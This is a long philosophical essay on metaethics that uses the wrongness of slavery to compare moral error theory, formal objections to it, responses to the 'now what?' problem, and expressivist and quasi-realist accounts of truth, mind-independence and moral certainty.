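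Streumer's principle for identifying properties is controversial. A closed figure with straight sides has three angles exactly when it has three sides, but having three angles and having three sides seem to be two different properties. Streumer thinks they are one property described in two ways. Robust realists can reject his principle and keep everything else they believe. Philosophers who think wrongness is a descriptive property need to answer his argument for the second premise instead.

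### Whether moral judgements claim so much

Most realists who reply to Mackie argue that there are reasons of the kind he found queer. Stephen Finlay, a former error theorist, agrees with Mackie that there are none, but in *The Error in the Error Theory* (2008) he denies that moral judgements presuppose them. Finlay calls what they supposedly presuppose "absolute authority", meaning that anyone who disregards a moral requirement is irrational, whatever he cares about. On Finlay's view, to call an act wrong is to say that it violates certain standards or frustrates certain ends. Slavery plainly violates some standards, so it can be true that slavery is wrong.

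Joyce pointed out that we condemn the Nazis without asking whether they shared our standards. Finlay replies that this shows only that we are not judging them by *their* standards, and we may well be judging them by ours. People also insist that slavery is wrong regardless of their own feelings. This is compatible with Finlay's view, because whether slavery violates a given standard does not depend on whether the speaker cares about that standard.

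Arguments with slaveholders are harder for Finlay to explain, because on his view people who have different standards in mind do not contradict each other. He thinks people seldom argue with anyone whose basic values they believe to be alien. People who argue with racists, for example, usually try to show that other races are no different in any essential quality, which assumes that the racist already accepts some principle about how to treat people who are alike. Finlay thinks that when people do condemn someone who shares none of their basic values, they leave out "by our standards" for rhetorical effect. By speaking as if the other person shared their standards, they demand that he adopt them.

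Finlay argues that even if everyone did assume that morality has absolute authority, our moral judgements could still be true. People once thought water was an element, but some of what they said about water was true. They also thought motion was absolute, when in fact things move only relative to something else. Finlay imagines an ancient mariner watching two ships, one at anchor and one adrift. The mariner says that the drifting ship has moved and the anchored one has not. This is true even if his theory of motion is mistaken. Talk of witches is different, because we count someone as a witch only if they have supernatural powers.

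Joyce thinks moral judgements are more like judgements about witches than judgements about motion. When people gave up the idea of absolute motion, they could go on talking about moving ships exactly as before. But he holds that the whole point of moral talk is to say that some acts are wrong, full stop, and that nothing relative to a standard could serve that purpose. In a later reply to Finlay, he said that his main argument depended on whether morality includes categorical imperatives that come from no institution, not on whether moral truth is relative.

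Finlay (2010), in *Errors upon Errors*, answers that this makes no difference, because an "ought" that depends neither on anyone's desires nor on any institution's rules is relative to nothing. Joyce therefore still has to show that moral judgements are not relative. Finlay adds that he and Joyce basically agree about what the world contains, but disagree about whether those contents are enough to make some moral claims true.

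Mackie himself may have been closer to Finlay than to Joyce. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, counts forty-six places in the first chapter of Mackie's book where he denies that there are objective values, and none where he denies that there are moral values. On Berker's reading, Mackie thought that our moral judgements carry a false claim to objectivity, but that moral values exist and depend on our concerns.

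Finlay's account still implies that many people are in error. Most people who condemn slavery think that a slaveholder who disagrees with them is mistaken, even if he reasons perfectly from his own standards. If Finlay is right, they misunderstand their own claim. But being wrong about what one's words mean is much less disturbing than being wrong in thinking that slavery is wrong. Error theorists therefore need to show that the claim to absolute authority is part of what "wrong" means, and it is hard to see how the ways people use the word could show this conclusively.

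### If slavery is not wrong, is it permissible?

Dworkin and Kramer complained that error theorists take sides in moral disputes. Other critics say that they contradict themselves. Streumer and Wodak (2021), in *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, set out this objection before replying to it. It needs two assumptions. One is the law of excluded middle, that for every proposition *p*, either *p* or not *p*. The other is duality, the principle that every action is either permissible or impermissible. With slavery in place of their example, which is lying, the argument goes like this:

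1. According to error theory, it is false that enslaving people is impermissible.
2. So, by excluded middle, enslaving people is not impermissible.
3. So, by duality, enslaving people is permissible.
4. But permissibility is also a moral property, so according to error theory it is false that enslaving people is permissible.

The third and fourth steps contradict each other. We could also start from the claim that it is false that enslaving people is permissible, and derive in the same way that enslaving people is impermissible. If the argument works, error theory is false whatever the world contains.

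Duality is part of standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, in which an act is permissible if and only if there is no obligation to refrain from it. Logicians relate possibility and necessity in the same way.

Streumer and Wodak think that error theorists should give up duality. They build on Joyce's example of *tapu*. Imagine a community that believes every object is either spiritually pure or spiritually impure. A sceptic tells them that a certain house is not spiritually impure, because there is no such thing as spiritual impurity. They reply that the house must then be spiritually pure, and that the sceptic has therefore contradicted himself. He has not, because he rejects both properties. If the objection to moral error theory were sound, a parallel objection would refute this sceptic, whose view is very probably true.

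Streumer and Wodak classify duality as a very general normative claim, even though it looks like a principle of logic, because it implies that every act is either permissible or impermissible, while remaining neutral about which acts are permissible. Error theorists already hold that normative claims of this kind are untrue. Streumer and Wodak also deny that "impermissible" just means "not permissible". The number 157 is neither permissible nor impermissible, just as a stone is neither mortal nor immortal.

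Wouter Kalf stays closer to ordinary logic about permission but gives up excluded middle. He thinks that moral judgements presuppose that there are moral properties. In the standard comparison, many philosophers say that "the present king of France is bald" and "the present king of France is not bald" are both neither true nor false, because France has no king. If "slavery is impermissible" likewise lacks a truth value, so does "slavery is not impermissible", and the argument above fails at its first step. Caleb Perl and Mark Schroeder have a version in which excluded middle fails for sentences but not for propositions.

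Streumer and Wodak doubt that "Slavery is impermissible" is comparable to "The present king of France is bald", which ascribes a real property to someone who does not exist. If error theorists are right, "Slavery is impermissible" ascribes a property that does not exist to something that does. It therefore resembles "Barack Obama has supernatural powers", which seems to be plainly false and to have a true negation. They don't regard this as decisive, but it is a good reason for error theorists to look for an alternative.

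Hamer (2026), in *Permissibility and Justifying Reasons in the Formal Objection to Moral Error Theory*, tries to keep both assumptions by distinguishing two ways in which an act can be permissible. Killing in self-defence is permissible because something justifies it, which Hamer calls strong permissibility. Pouring some coffee is permissible only because there is no reason against it, which is weak permissibility. An act is strongly impermissible if a moral reason requires people not to do it, and weakly impermissible if nothing justifies it. Duality holds between weak permissibility and strong impermissibility, and between strong permissibility and weak impermissibility. Error theorists deny only that acts are strongly permissible or strongly impermissible, and duality does not hold between those two notions.

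On Hamer's solution, enslaving people is weakly permissible, because no moral reason requires anyone to refrain, and also weakly impermissible, because no moral reason justifies it. These claims are consistent, but an error theorist who adopts this solution has to accept that slavery is permissible in one sense, which Streumer and Wodak avoid. An error theorist who says that slavery is weakly permissible should add that it is also weakly impermissible.

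Christine Tiefensee, who pressed the formal objection in *Ought and Error* (2020), thinks error theory has a more basic problem than duality. In *Why formal objections to the error theory are sound*, Tiefensee and Wheeler ask error theorists to explain how "obligatory" and "permissible" differ in meaning. We ordinarily explain such differences by saying when one claim would be true and the other false, but error theorists hold that neither kind of claim is ever true.

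They give an example that does not use duality. Suppose an act is obligatory if people do it in every morally good state of affairs. Then it is false that an act is obligatory only if there is a good state in which people do not do it. Error theorists deny that there are any good states, so every act meets the condition trivially, and it is obligatory to enslave people and also obligatory not to.

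Tiefensee and Wheeler also ask how "slavery is wrong" and "lying is wrong" can differ in meaning if both are false in all possible circumstances. Many theories of meaning distinguish sentences by the circumstances in which they are true, so they would give these two the same meaning. Realists face a smaller problem because they can distinguish necessarily true moral claims from necessarily false ones.

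Tiefensee and Wheeler are not impressed by the sceptic about purity. Gottlob Frege thought his principle about sets was consistent until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it, and Frege could not have answered Russell by saying that the principle still seemed fine. A formal objection to a view about purity also needs an answer. Tiefensee and Wheeler add that "pure" is an ordinary predicate, while obligation and permission are modal notions like necessity, so the objection may not carry over from one to the other. In response to the example of the number 157, they point out that the metal iron is neither a transitive nor an intransitive verb, but this does not show that a verb can be neither.

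In *Do formal objections to the error theory overgeneralize?*, Streumer and Wodak (2023) defend their analogy and argue that formal objections are also in tension with views other than error theory. In *On the Alleged Error of Formal Objections to Normative Error Theory*, Joaquin (2023) argues that the outcome depends on which logic one assumes, because obligation and permission need not be duals in a non-classical logic.

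Frege's case differs from the sceptic's because Russell derived a contradiction from principles that Frege accepted, whereas the sceptic about purity never accepted that everything is either pure or impure. Tiefensee and Wheeler are right that error theorists need to explain what moral words mean, but there may be a simple explanation. Suppose an act is obligatory if an objective moral rule requires it and permissible if such a rule allows it. If there are no such rules, no act is obligatory or permissible, but the two words still differ in meaning. An error theorist who thinks objective rules merely happen not to exist can also say in which circumstances "slavery is wrong" would be true and "lying is wrong" false. One who thinks such rules could not exist needs a theory of how necessarily false sentences differ in meaning, but so does anyone who wants to explain why "seven is even" and "nine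 is prime" do not mean the same thing.

### What to do with the judgement

If error theory is true, people who accept it still have to decide whether to keep saying that slavery is wrong, which philosophers call the "now what?" problem. In *Morality*, a review of Joyce's 2024 book *Morality: From Error to Fiction*, Morris (2025) describes this as the practical question of what would best serve the error theorist's interests, and perhaps other people's. It cannot be a moral question, because then no answer would be true. Streumer denies that there are normative truths of any kind, so on his view it cannot even be true that we ought to do what serves our interests.

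If someone says that masters have a moral right to their slaves and that the slaves are better off for it, any error theorist can reply that there is no such right and that the slaves are not better off. Error theorists disagree about whether to add that slavery is wrong.

Richard Garner's position is known as moral abolitionism, a confusing name here because it refers to abolishing moral judgement rather than slavery. *The End of Morality*, Cannon's review of a collection of essays that Garner edited with Joyce, describes it as the view that we would be better off without moral thought and talk. A moral abolitionist arguing with a defender of slavery can describe what happens to enslaved people, appeal to whatever sympathy his opponent has, and support laws that would stop him. But he would not call his opponent wicked or say that slavery is unjust.

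The obvious objection is that he would give up moral arguments, which helped to end slavery. Morris, who is sympathetic to moral abolitionism, agrees that they helped, but points out that moral arguments for keeping slavery were among the strongest obstacles to ending it. He also cites a study of 33 nations by Lazar Stankov and Jihyun Lee (2016). Seven of the ten countries where people put most emphasis on morality in everyday life had attitudes more favourable to violence than average, and eight of the ten where they put least had attitudes less favourable than average. This is weak evidence for dropping moral talk. Countries where people emphasise morality may differ from the rest in wealth, religion and recent history, and the study does not show what would happen if people stopped making moral judgements.

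Joyce recommends that we go on saying that slavery is wrong without believing it, a view called fictionalism. He thinks a fictionalist can be outraged by slavery without believing that it is wrong, just as someone caught up in a film can be frightened without believing that he is in danger. A fictionalist remembers that morality is a fiction only when he is doing philosophy or something else prompts the question. Joyce thinks this attitude keeps the practical benefits of moral belief, because it ends deliberation, shows other people that we share their values, and helps us resist temptation.

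In the argument about slavery, a fictionalist sounds like anyone else until his opponent asks whether it is really true that slavery is wrong. If he answers honestly, he has to say that it isn't. Morris objects that the fictionalist is likely to abandon the fiction just when it matters. Suppose he stands to inherit a plantation. He knows at some level that he adopted his principles because they were useful and can revise them when they stop being useful, so it is not clear why "slavery is wrong" would do much to restrain him.

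Morris also worries that fictionalists will play along with whatever moral norms are current, which in a slave society would support slavery. Joyce answers that he is asking what a population of informed error theorists should do, and that they would keep only the parts of morality that do good. Morris replies that error theorists actually live among people who believe in morality, including the harmful parts.

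Olson proposes conservationism, on which error theorists go on believing that slavery is wrong and attend to error theory only when doing philosophy. Conservationists mean it when they tell a defender of slavery that he is wrong, so they have no trouble with motivation or sincerity. But they then have two beliefs that cannot both be true. Cowie, in *Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory*, doubts that people can keep their moral judgements separate from their philosophy in this way without irrationality or an unworkable kind of cognitive dissonance. People do hold inconsistent beliefs for years, but usually because they have not noticed the inconsistency. Conservationists are already aware of theirs, and an opponent may well bring it up.

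Some error theorists would replace the judgement that slavery is wrong with a different one. They might still say "slavery is wrong", but mean that slavery violates the standards we accept, or would accept if we were better informed. Finlay thinks people already mean this, whereas these error theorists propose it as a reform. Matt Lutz calls the general strategy substitutionism. The new judgement can be true, and an error theorist can consistently believe it. But a defender of slavery can also agree that slavery violates our standards, and say that he has never accepted them.

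In *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists*, Svoboda proposes replacing moral beliefs with attitudes that are neither true nor false. "Slavery is wrong" would then express opposition to slavery. A defender of slavery could not agree with that sentence and continue to defend slavery, because agreeing would mean opposing it. But anyone who adopts this proposal also faces the difficulties of expressivism, such as explaining what "wrong" means in "if slavery is wrong, the law should forbid it", which someone can accept without opposing slavery.

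Conservationism requires the least change from people in an actual dispute about slavery, and it fails only when somebody raises the philosophical question. Fictionalism is more consistent, but it depends on the untested psychological claim that people can be moved as strongly by principles they know to be untrue as by ones they believe. Replacing the judgement with an attitude avoids both problems, if expressivists can make their account of moral language work.

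### What error theorists make of the five claims

Error theorists reject truth. They also reject reach and independence as they stand, since both imply that slavery is wrong, but they can accept conditional versions of both. If anything is wrong in the sense people intend, its wrongness does not depend on whether slaveholders, or everyone, approved of it. Error theorists need something like this condition to be part of what people mean by "wrong", because they think nothing in the world can satisfy it.

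An error theorist thinks that both sides of a moral disagreement are mistaken. Even if he rejects duality, he can still say that their judgements conflict. They cannot both be true, but neither has to be, just as a shirt cannot be both red all over and green all over but may be neither. On this view, abolitionists and slaveholders were disagreeing about a moral status that slavery did not have, whereas they might have been talking past each other if Finlay is right about what "wrong" means.

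Error theorists do not dispute how sure people are that slavery is wrong. Olson explains the conviction partly by its evolutionary usefulness, Streumer argues that nobody can fully believe error theory, and Cowie argues that every rival theory also implies moral conclusions that we find intolerable. Cowie concedes that explanations like Olson's achieve little. He has yet to meet anyone who rejected error theory because it is incompatible with the immorality of the Holocaust and then changed their mind on learning where that judgement came from.

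## Expressivism: condemning slavery without describing a fact

Svoboda wants error theorists to use the words "slavery is wrong" to express opposition to slavery. Expressivists think people already use the words this way. On their view, someone who condemns slavery is not trying to describe a moral fact, so he makes no mistake if there are no such facts.

### From exclamation marks to norms

Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), compared "Stealing money is wrong" to "Stealing money!!", with exclamation marks whose shape and thickness show a special sort of moral disapproval. On this view, if I tell a planter that he did wrong to buy a woman, the only fact I state is that he bought her, and "wrong" works like a tone of horror. I express my horror without stating that I feel it, just as someone can sound bored without saying that he is. Ayer rejected the view that moral judgements report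 the speaker's feelings, because a man can admit without contradiction that he sometimes approves of what is wrong.

Ayer also thought that people never really argue about values. An abolitionist and a slave trader can argue about how many captives die at sea, and the abolitionist may hope that the trader will change his attitude once he knows the number. But Ayer thought that if they agree about all the facts and still differ in their attitudes to slavery, they have nothing left to argue about and can only abuse each other.

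Later expressivists describe more complicated attitudes. For Blackburn, someone who thinks slavery is wrong disapproves of it and also disapproves of people who don't, whereas a child who hates spinach doesn't disapprove of people who like it. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard held that to call an act wrong is to accept norms about when guilt and blame make sense. He later put the view in terms of plans. *Expressivism and moral independence* (Salinger, 2023) quotes his slogan that "questions of what we ought to do are questions of what to do".

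Gibbard argues from disagreement. Two people might agree about everything that happens on a plantation, including how much misery and profit it produces, and still disagree about whether it is wrong, even if both understand what "wrong" means. So no definition of "wrong" in terms of misery or profit captures their disagreement. Gibbard, who first argued this way about the word "rational", concluded that philosophers should explain what it is to *judge* that something is wrong, rather than what it is to *be* wrong.

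Expressivists and error theorists can agree that the world contains no irreducibly normative facts. In *Fallibility without Facts*, Gamester (2022) explains why expressivists do not infer from this that people are making a mistake. On their view, a moral judgement is more like a desire than a description, and a desire for slavery to end cannot misdescribe anything, even if it goes unsatisfied.

In Blackburn's *An Ethical Dialogue* (2023), a quasi-realist complains that the realist's moral facts are a "fifth wheel". Expressivists are horrified when they hear what people did in the concentration camps, while the realist, on this account, must first consult a separate world of duties and prohibitions. This is a little unfair, since a realist can be horrified at once and think his horror is a response to how wrong the acts were. But Blackburn can more easily explain why moral attitudes matter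 to us, since they let people trust and cooperate with one another. It is harder to say what would go wrong if people had false beliefs about moral facts that have no effects.

But people also say it is *true* that slavery is wrong, and that it would be wrong whatever anyone thought. If expressivists had to follow Ayer and reject such claims, they too would be telling people to give up much of what they believe about slavery.

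### Minimal truth

Quasi-realists try to show that expressivists are entitled to say these things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and quasi-realism* describes two ways to do this, which Blackburn calls the fast track and the slow track. On the fast track, the quasi-realist first justifies calling moral sentences true, and expects most of the other things realists say to follow. On the slow track, the quasi-realist justifies the things realists say one at a time. Blackburn uses both, because results on the slow track make it more plausible that expressivists are entitled to call moral sentences true.

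The fast track depends on a minimal theory of truth, on which "it is true that slavery is wrong" means no more than "slavery is wrong". Expressivists can treat "it is a fact that slavery is wrong" and "slavery has the property of wrongness" in the same way. Someone who disapproves of slavery can then assert all these sentences, because each expresses his disapproval. Blackburn explains "really" in a similar way. When we say that the people who ran the camps were really evil, we signal that we don't regard our reaction as even debatable.

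Kramer thinks that quasi-realists who say all this no longer disagree with his kind of realist. Salinger summarises a reply by Jamie Dreier, who argues that the two sides still differ over what explains the fact that someone judges slavery to be wrong. A realist has to mention wrongness, since he thinks the judgement is about it, while an expressivist mentions only an attitude to slavery. This is a real disagreement about the people who judge, but the two sides can agree about slavery itself.

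On the minimal theory of truth, a planter who approves of slavery can also say that it is true that slavery is permissible, and he uses "true" as competently as we do. We will say that he is wrong, since we disapprove of slavery, and he will say the same of us. The minimal theory favours neither side. It also does not help anyone understand how his own judgement might be mistaken, because, as Gamester points out, it only lets him restate that judgement.

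### Slavery in a world that approves of it

Expressivists deny that slavery would stop being wrong if everyone came to approve of it, though expressivism can seem to imply that it would. They can deny this by distinguishing the attitude we have now from the attitude we would have if we approved of slavery.

Imagine a country where people buy and sell slaves and nobody objects. Overseers whip those who work too slowly, and traders sell children away from their mothers. Even the enslaved think this is how things should be. We live there too and approve of slavery like everyone else.

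If we were *in that country*, we would, by stipulation, approve of slavery. If someone there asked us whether it was wrong, we would sincerely say no.

As we are *now*, we are appalled by what goes on in that country. We disapprove of the whippings and the sales, and it does not reassure us to learn that everybody there, including ourselves, is content with them. Most of us would find it even more disturbing that the enslaved had learned to accept their treatment.

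When we say that slavery would be wrong even if we all approved of it, we express the attitude we have now. We condemn slavery in the imagined situation by our present standards. Our approval is part of that situation, and by those standards it does not excuse slavery. Similarly, in an old riddle, a dog would still have four legs if people called its tail a leg, because we use "leg" in our own sense even when we describe a world where people use it differently.

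Sinclair (2008), in *Free Thinking for Expressivists*, adds that the judgements we make do depend on our attitudes. If he suddenly became enthusiastic about torture, he might declare that torture was right. But his judgement would be misguided because of the pain torture causes, which would be the same as before.

Suppose someone denies independence, saying that slavery is wrong if we think it is and not wrong if we don't. On Sinclair's account, he is committing himself to condemning slavery exactly when he finds that he condemns it. He approves of settling moral questions by looking at his own opinions rather than at what happens to the enslaved. He would also have to think that slaveholders could put everything right by giving the whole population a drug that made them approve of slavery. Blackburn calls this sort of moral outlook absurd. So expressivists affirm independence as a moral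 claim about what people's attitudes to slavery should respond to.

Nick Zangwill objected that independence is more basic than this. People can give up a moral opinion and continue to think morally, but someone who thought his moral judgements were correct merely because he made them would not have grasped what a moral judgement is. Sinclair agrees and tries to explain why. He imagines Freddy, who uses the word "blad" to express disapproval and thinks that whatever he calls blad is blad. If someone asks Freddy why kicking dogs is blad, he can only answer that he thinks it is, or that he disapproves of it. Neither answer gives anyone else a reason to disapprove. Faye has a similar word, "bland", but thinks its correct use depends on something other than her use of it. She can say that kicking dogs is bland because it hurts them, and this might persuade someone.

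Sinclair thinks that the point of moral language is to coordinate what people feel and do, and only Faye's word can do this. So anyone who uses moral words for this purpose has to accept that what is wrong doesn't depend on his own judgements. He doesn't have to accept that it is independent of other reactions, because a community could coordinate well around the principle that an act is wrong if it makes Gordon Brown blush. Its members would be thinking morally, though badly. Sinclair could say the same of the person in Dworkin's example who thinks that an act is wrong only as long as most people recoil from it.

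### Moral words after "if"

So far expressivists have relied on sentences in which someone condemns something. People also use "wrong" when they are not condemning anything, as in the first line of this argument:

1. If slavery is wrong, then capturing people to sell as slaves is wrong.
2. Slavery is wrong.
3. So capturing people to sell as slaves is wrong.

The argument is valid. Someone who says the second line disapproves of slavery, but a person who sees nothing wrong with slavery can accept the first. So "slavery is wrong" cannot express disapproval in the first line. It cannot mean "boo to slavery!" there either, because "if boo to slavery!" makes no sense. But if the words mean different things in the two lines, the argument equivocates. It would be like arguing that if Tom is at the bank he is near the river, that Tom is at the bank cashing a cheque, and that he is therefore near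 the river. Philosophers call this the embedding problem, or the Frege-Geach problem, after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach.

The usual reply is that "if" connects commitments, which can be beliefs or attitudes. Sinclair begins with "if it rains, it pours". Someone who says this commits himself to believing that it is pouring if he comes to believe that it is raining, and to rejecting the belief that it is raining if he rejects the belief that it is pouring. Someone who accepts the first line of the argument about slavery likewise commits himself to disapproving of the captures if he comes to disapprove of slavery. Blackburn calls this tying oneself to a tree of commitments. If a person accepts the first two lines but refuses to disapprove of the captures, he breaks his own commitment.

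Sinclair treats "not" in a similar way. Someone who says that slavery is not wrong rejects disapproval of it and is ready to oppose people who disapprove. This is more than having no view, just as an atheist's denial that God exists is more than an agnostic's lack of belief.

Blackburn thinks that people invented moral predicates to examine how their attitudes fit together. Similarly, nobody thinks that "sucks" describes a mysterious property of football teams, but the word lets a fan say that if Tottenham sucks then Everton is even worse, which he could not express with a sneer alone.

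Critics doubt that this explains why the argument is *valid*. If someone believes the premises of a valid argument about the weather and denies its conclusion, his beliefs cannot all be true. On Blackburn's account, a person who condemns slavery but not the captures seems to have what Blackburn calls a fracture in his attitudes, which might be a fault of character rather than logic. The reply handles the simple argument above well enough, because someone who accepts the first line has ruled out the combination for himself. But expressivists need an account that works for every kind of sentence that can contain a moral word. Berker has asked, for instance, what quasi-realists can mean by "because" when they say that slavery is not wrong *because* we think it is.

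### Whether independence is a moral claim

Sun (2022), in *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence*, sets aside the problem of logic and attacks the expressivist reading of independence as a moral claim. Sun asks why, if that reading is right, so many people, including most philosophers who write about independence, take it for a claim about the nature of morality. People can usually tell whether they are making a moral demand. Expressivists would have a motive to misread the claim, since their theory has no room for moral facts that hold independently of us, but other philosophers would not, because the moral claim is compatible with any theory of what moral judgements mean.

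Sun describes a community in which a catastrophe has changed everyone's character and, as a result, all their moral views. They might reject the principle that killing an innocent person is wrong. Yet most of us would expect them to still think that making a moral judgement is not enough to make it correct. Sun argues that if this belief in independence were one of their moral views, we should expect it to have changed with the rest.

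Sinclair can answer that this is the one moral view they cannot give up while still making moral judgements. Sun therefore changes the story so that the catastrophe has given people new moral dispositions, but they have not yet made any moral judgements and do not plan to. We still expect them to be disposed to accept independence, even though they are not using moral concepts.

The second story does not seem to be much of a problem for Sinclair. If nobody can make moral judgements without accepting independence, then people disposed to make them are also disposed to accept it. Sun's question about why independence seems unlike other moral claims is harder to answer. Perhaps independence does not sound like part of any moral outlook because every outlook includes it. But Sun points out that the wrongness of torturing babies for fun seems almost as basic, and nobody mistakes that for a claim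 about the nature of morality.

Warenski, in *Defending Moral Mind-Independence*, finds a different gap in Sinclair's account. Faye says that kicking dogs is bland because it hurts them, but that is a reason only for someone who accepts a principle against causing needless pain. On an expressivist view, accepting the principle is itself a matter of attitude. If expressivists say that a principle is correct when a person would keep it after improving his attitudes by his own lights, some people will keep terrible principles. Warenski imagines a man who has slowly become indifferent to the suffering of animals and regards the change as progress. A planter who reflected on slavery might come to see his indifference to the suffering of enslaved people in the same way. Warenski concludes that Sinclair has made moral claims independent of the attitudes people happen to have, but not of the ones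 they would have on reflection.

### Whether expressivism turns into subjectivism

Subjectivists hold that slavery is wrong if and only if the person judging it disapproves of it. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons have argued that expressivists can avoid this kind of relativism with the help of the minimal theory of truth. Suikkanen, in *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism*, argues that they cannot. With slavery as the example, the argument is:

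1. Slavery is wrong if and only if I can now use the sentence "slavery is wrong" correctly.
2. I can now use that sentence correctly if and only if I can now assert it sincerely.
3. I can now assert it sincerely if and only if I disapprove of slavery.
4. So slavery is wrong if and only if I disapprove of slavery.

The first line is supposed to be trivial, like saying that grass is green if and only if I can correctly say that it is. Most people would reject the second, because they think a sincere statement can be incorrect. Suikkanen imagines a racist who says, sincerely, that it is wrong to give minorities equal rights. An expressivist will want to say that the racist's statement is false. If the expressivist means that it fails to match the moral facts, he has given up expressivism. If he is only expressing his own support for equal rights, that explains why he *thinks* the statement is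 incorrect, but not why it *is* incorrect.

Suikkanen notes that even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that wrongness and my disapproval in fact go together. It does not imply that slavery is wrong because I disapprove of it, or that it would cease to be wrong if I stopped, so it is consistent with independence. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two always matched, and my own disapproval would be the best possible evidence that slavery is wrong. A slaveholder could use the same argument to reach a conclusion about his own attitudes.

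The argument seems to use "correctly" in two senses. If using "slavery is wrong" correctly just means following the rules for the words, then sincerity may be enough, as the second line requires. But the first line is then no longer trivial, since a slaveholder who says "slavery is permissible" also follows the rules, and we don't conclude that slavery is permissible. If using the sentence correctly means saying something that is so, the first line is trivial, but the second becomes the claim that my sincere moral judgements are always right. An expressivist can reject that claim on moral grounds, as arrogant.

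Suikkanen would still want to know what it could be for slavery not to be wrong while I disapprove of it. I know how my belief about the colour of grass could be false, because the grass could be some other colour. Expressivists need to explain how a person's own moral judgements could be mistaken.

### How one's own convictions could be mistaken

Blackburn's answer begins with qualities he admires in people who form opinions, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that he has them all. So when he thinks that one of his moral views might be mistaken, he is thinking that he might abandon it if he improved in these ways.

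This describes many real doubts well. A merchant in 1750 with a share in a slave ship might have wondered whether the trade was as acceptable as everyone said. On Blackburn's account, he would have been wondering whether he would still accept it if he knew what happened below deck and could imagine being there himself.

Egan's *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) concerns stable moral convictions, which would survive every change that the person holding them would count as an improvement. If a slaveholder's approval of slavery is stable, we can still say that he is mistaken, because we disapprove of slavery. Now suppose that my own disapproval is stable. On Blackburn's account, to suspect that it is mistaken is to suspect that it is not stable, so I cannot think that it is both stable and mistaken. Egan concludes that, if quasi-realists are right, I cannot be fundamentally wrong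 about morality, though other people can.

If an opponent of slavery can conclude that he is immune from error about it, a slaveholder can use the same reasoning to conclude that he is immune too. If each is entitled to think that he alone cannot be fundamentally wrong, that does not show which of them is right.

Some later replies try to account for the missing doubt, and others try to show that we can do without it. Ridge's *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015) starts from the fact that ordinary people say "I believe this, but I might be mistaken" about moral matters, and asks whether quasi-realists can make sense of this when the supposed error is fundamental. Lenman's *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) argues that the asymmetry is less worrying once we consider what is bad about smugness. An expressivist might add that a person can be humble by listening to critics and doubting each of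 his convictions in turn, which Blackburn compares to standing on one part of a boat to inspect the others. But this does not make sense of the thought that his whole moral outlook might be wrong even after every revision he would approve of.

Gamester thinks that the earlier replies fail and suggests that when two reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally, it is indeterminate which is correct. This removes the asymmetry, because neither side can claim special protection from error. But if a slaveholder's outlook could be reasonable in the relevant sense, it could be indeterminate whether slavery is wrong, and most people do not think this is even slightly indeterminate. An expressivist who adopts this solution therefore needs a standard of reasonableness that excludes every outlook on which slavery is acceptable, and has to defend that standard against coherent, well-informed slaveholders.

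### What it is to be certain

People are not only opposed to slavery but certain that it is wrong, and expressivists have to explain what this certainty is. Michael Smith, in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002), argued that they will find this difficult. A moral judgement can vary in three ways:

- *Certitude* is how confident someone is that the thing is wrong.
- *Importance* is how wrong he thinks it is.
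- *Robustness* is how well his confidence would survive new information and further thought.

All three are high in the case of slavery, so they are easy to confuse, but they can vary separately. Someone may be certain that jumping a queue is wrong and think it trivial. He may also suspect, without being at all sure, that eating meat is a very serious wrong. A student who has just heard a brilliant lecture on the subject may be confident for a week and then change his mind.

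An attitude such as disapproval can vary in strength and in how stable that strength is over time. Stability seems to correspond to the robustness of a moral judgment. But strength cannot correspond to both certitude and importance, because they vary separately. If the strength of someone's disapproval is how wrong they think something is, expressivists have no feature of the attitude left to account for how confident they are that it is wrong.

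Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, describes a solution that Smith considered, the proposal that to value something is to want to want it. The strength of the outer desire could then represent how certain the person is, and the strength of the inner one how important they think the matter is. Smith objected that one could just as well assign them the other way round. The proposal also gets motivation wrong. The person actually has only the outer desire, so a strong outer desire would always outweigh a weak one, whatever the strengths of the inner desires. But a faint suspicion that something is a grave wrong sometimes moves people more than a firm belief that something else is a minor one.

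Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, replies that expressivists can appeal to ordinary beliefs. For him, someone who makes a moral judgement favours doing whatever a certain kind of advisor would recommend, and believes that such an advisor would recommend the action in question. Certitude is the person's confidence in that belief, and importance is how strongly they think the advisor would feel. Someone certain that slavery is a great wrong is therefore certain that the kind of advisor they trust would be strongly against it. The view is still expressivist because the meaning of "wrong" does not settle which advisor to trust. One person may want an altruist and another someone who knows the will of God.

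Lenman makes a similar suggestion, with an improved version of oneself as the advisor. He can be sure that Improved Lenman would want him to give up smoking, even if he has no idea whether Improved Lenman thinks it is time he got married.

These proposals work well for smoking but less well for slavery. Suppose we learned that better-informed and cleverer versions of ourselves would approve of slavery. Few of us would conclude that slavery was acceptable. We would think something had gone wrong with them and stop trusting their advice. So we seem to be surer that slavery is wrong than of what any advisor would say, and we use that judgement to decide which advisors to trust. Ridge admits that his account does not extend easily to people's confidence in their choice of advisor, but he thinks that this affects few cases and that common sense may not recognise degrees of confidence in them.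 The conviction that slavery is wrong may be one of those cases, and people do say they are certain of it.

Other expressivists look for more structure in the attitudes themselves. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* draws on Spinoza's remark that a mind torn between two contrary emotions vacillates, as it does when in doubt. If moral uncertainty is ambivalence, then being certain that slavery is wrong would presumably mean having no conflicting attitude toward it. This fits slavery better than the advisor accounts do, though a person can also feel drawn to something he is sure is wrong. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that any version of expressivism with a chance of solving the Frege-Geach problem can also solve Smith's problem. If so, expressivists do not face a separate difficulty about certainty, but their account of it depends on solving the Frege-Geach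 problem.

### The five claims as expressions of attitude

A quasi-realist can assert truth and independence in the same words as a realist. He can also assert reach, because disapproval can be directed at the past. When he says that eighteenth-century slaveholders did wrong, he condemns their actions by his own standards, and their approval of those actions makes no difference.

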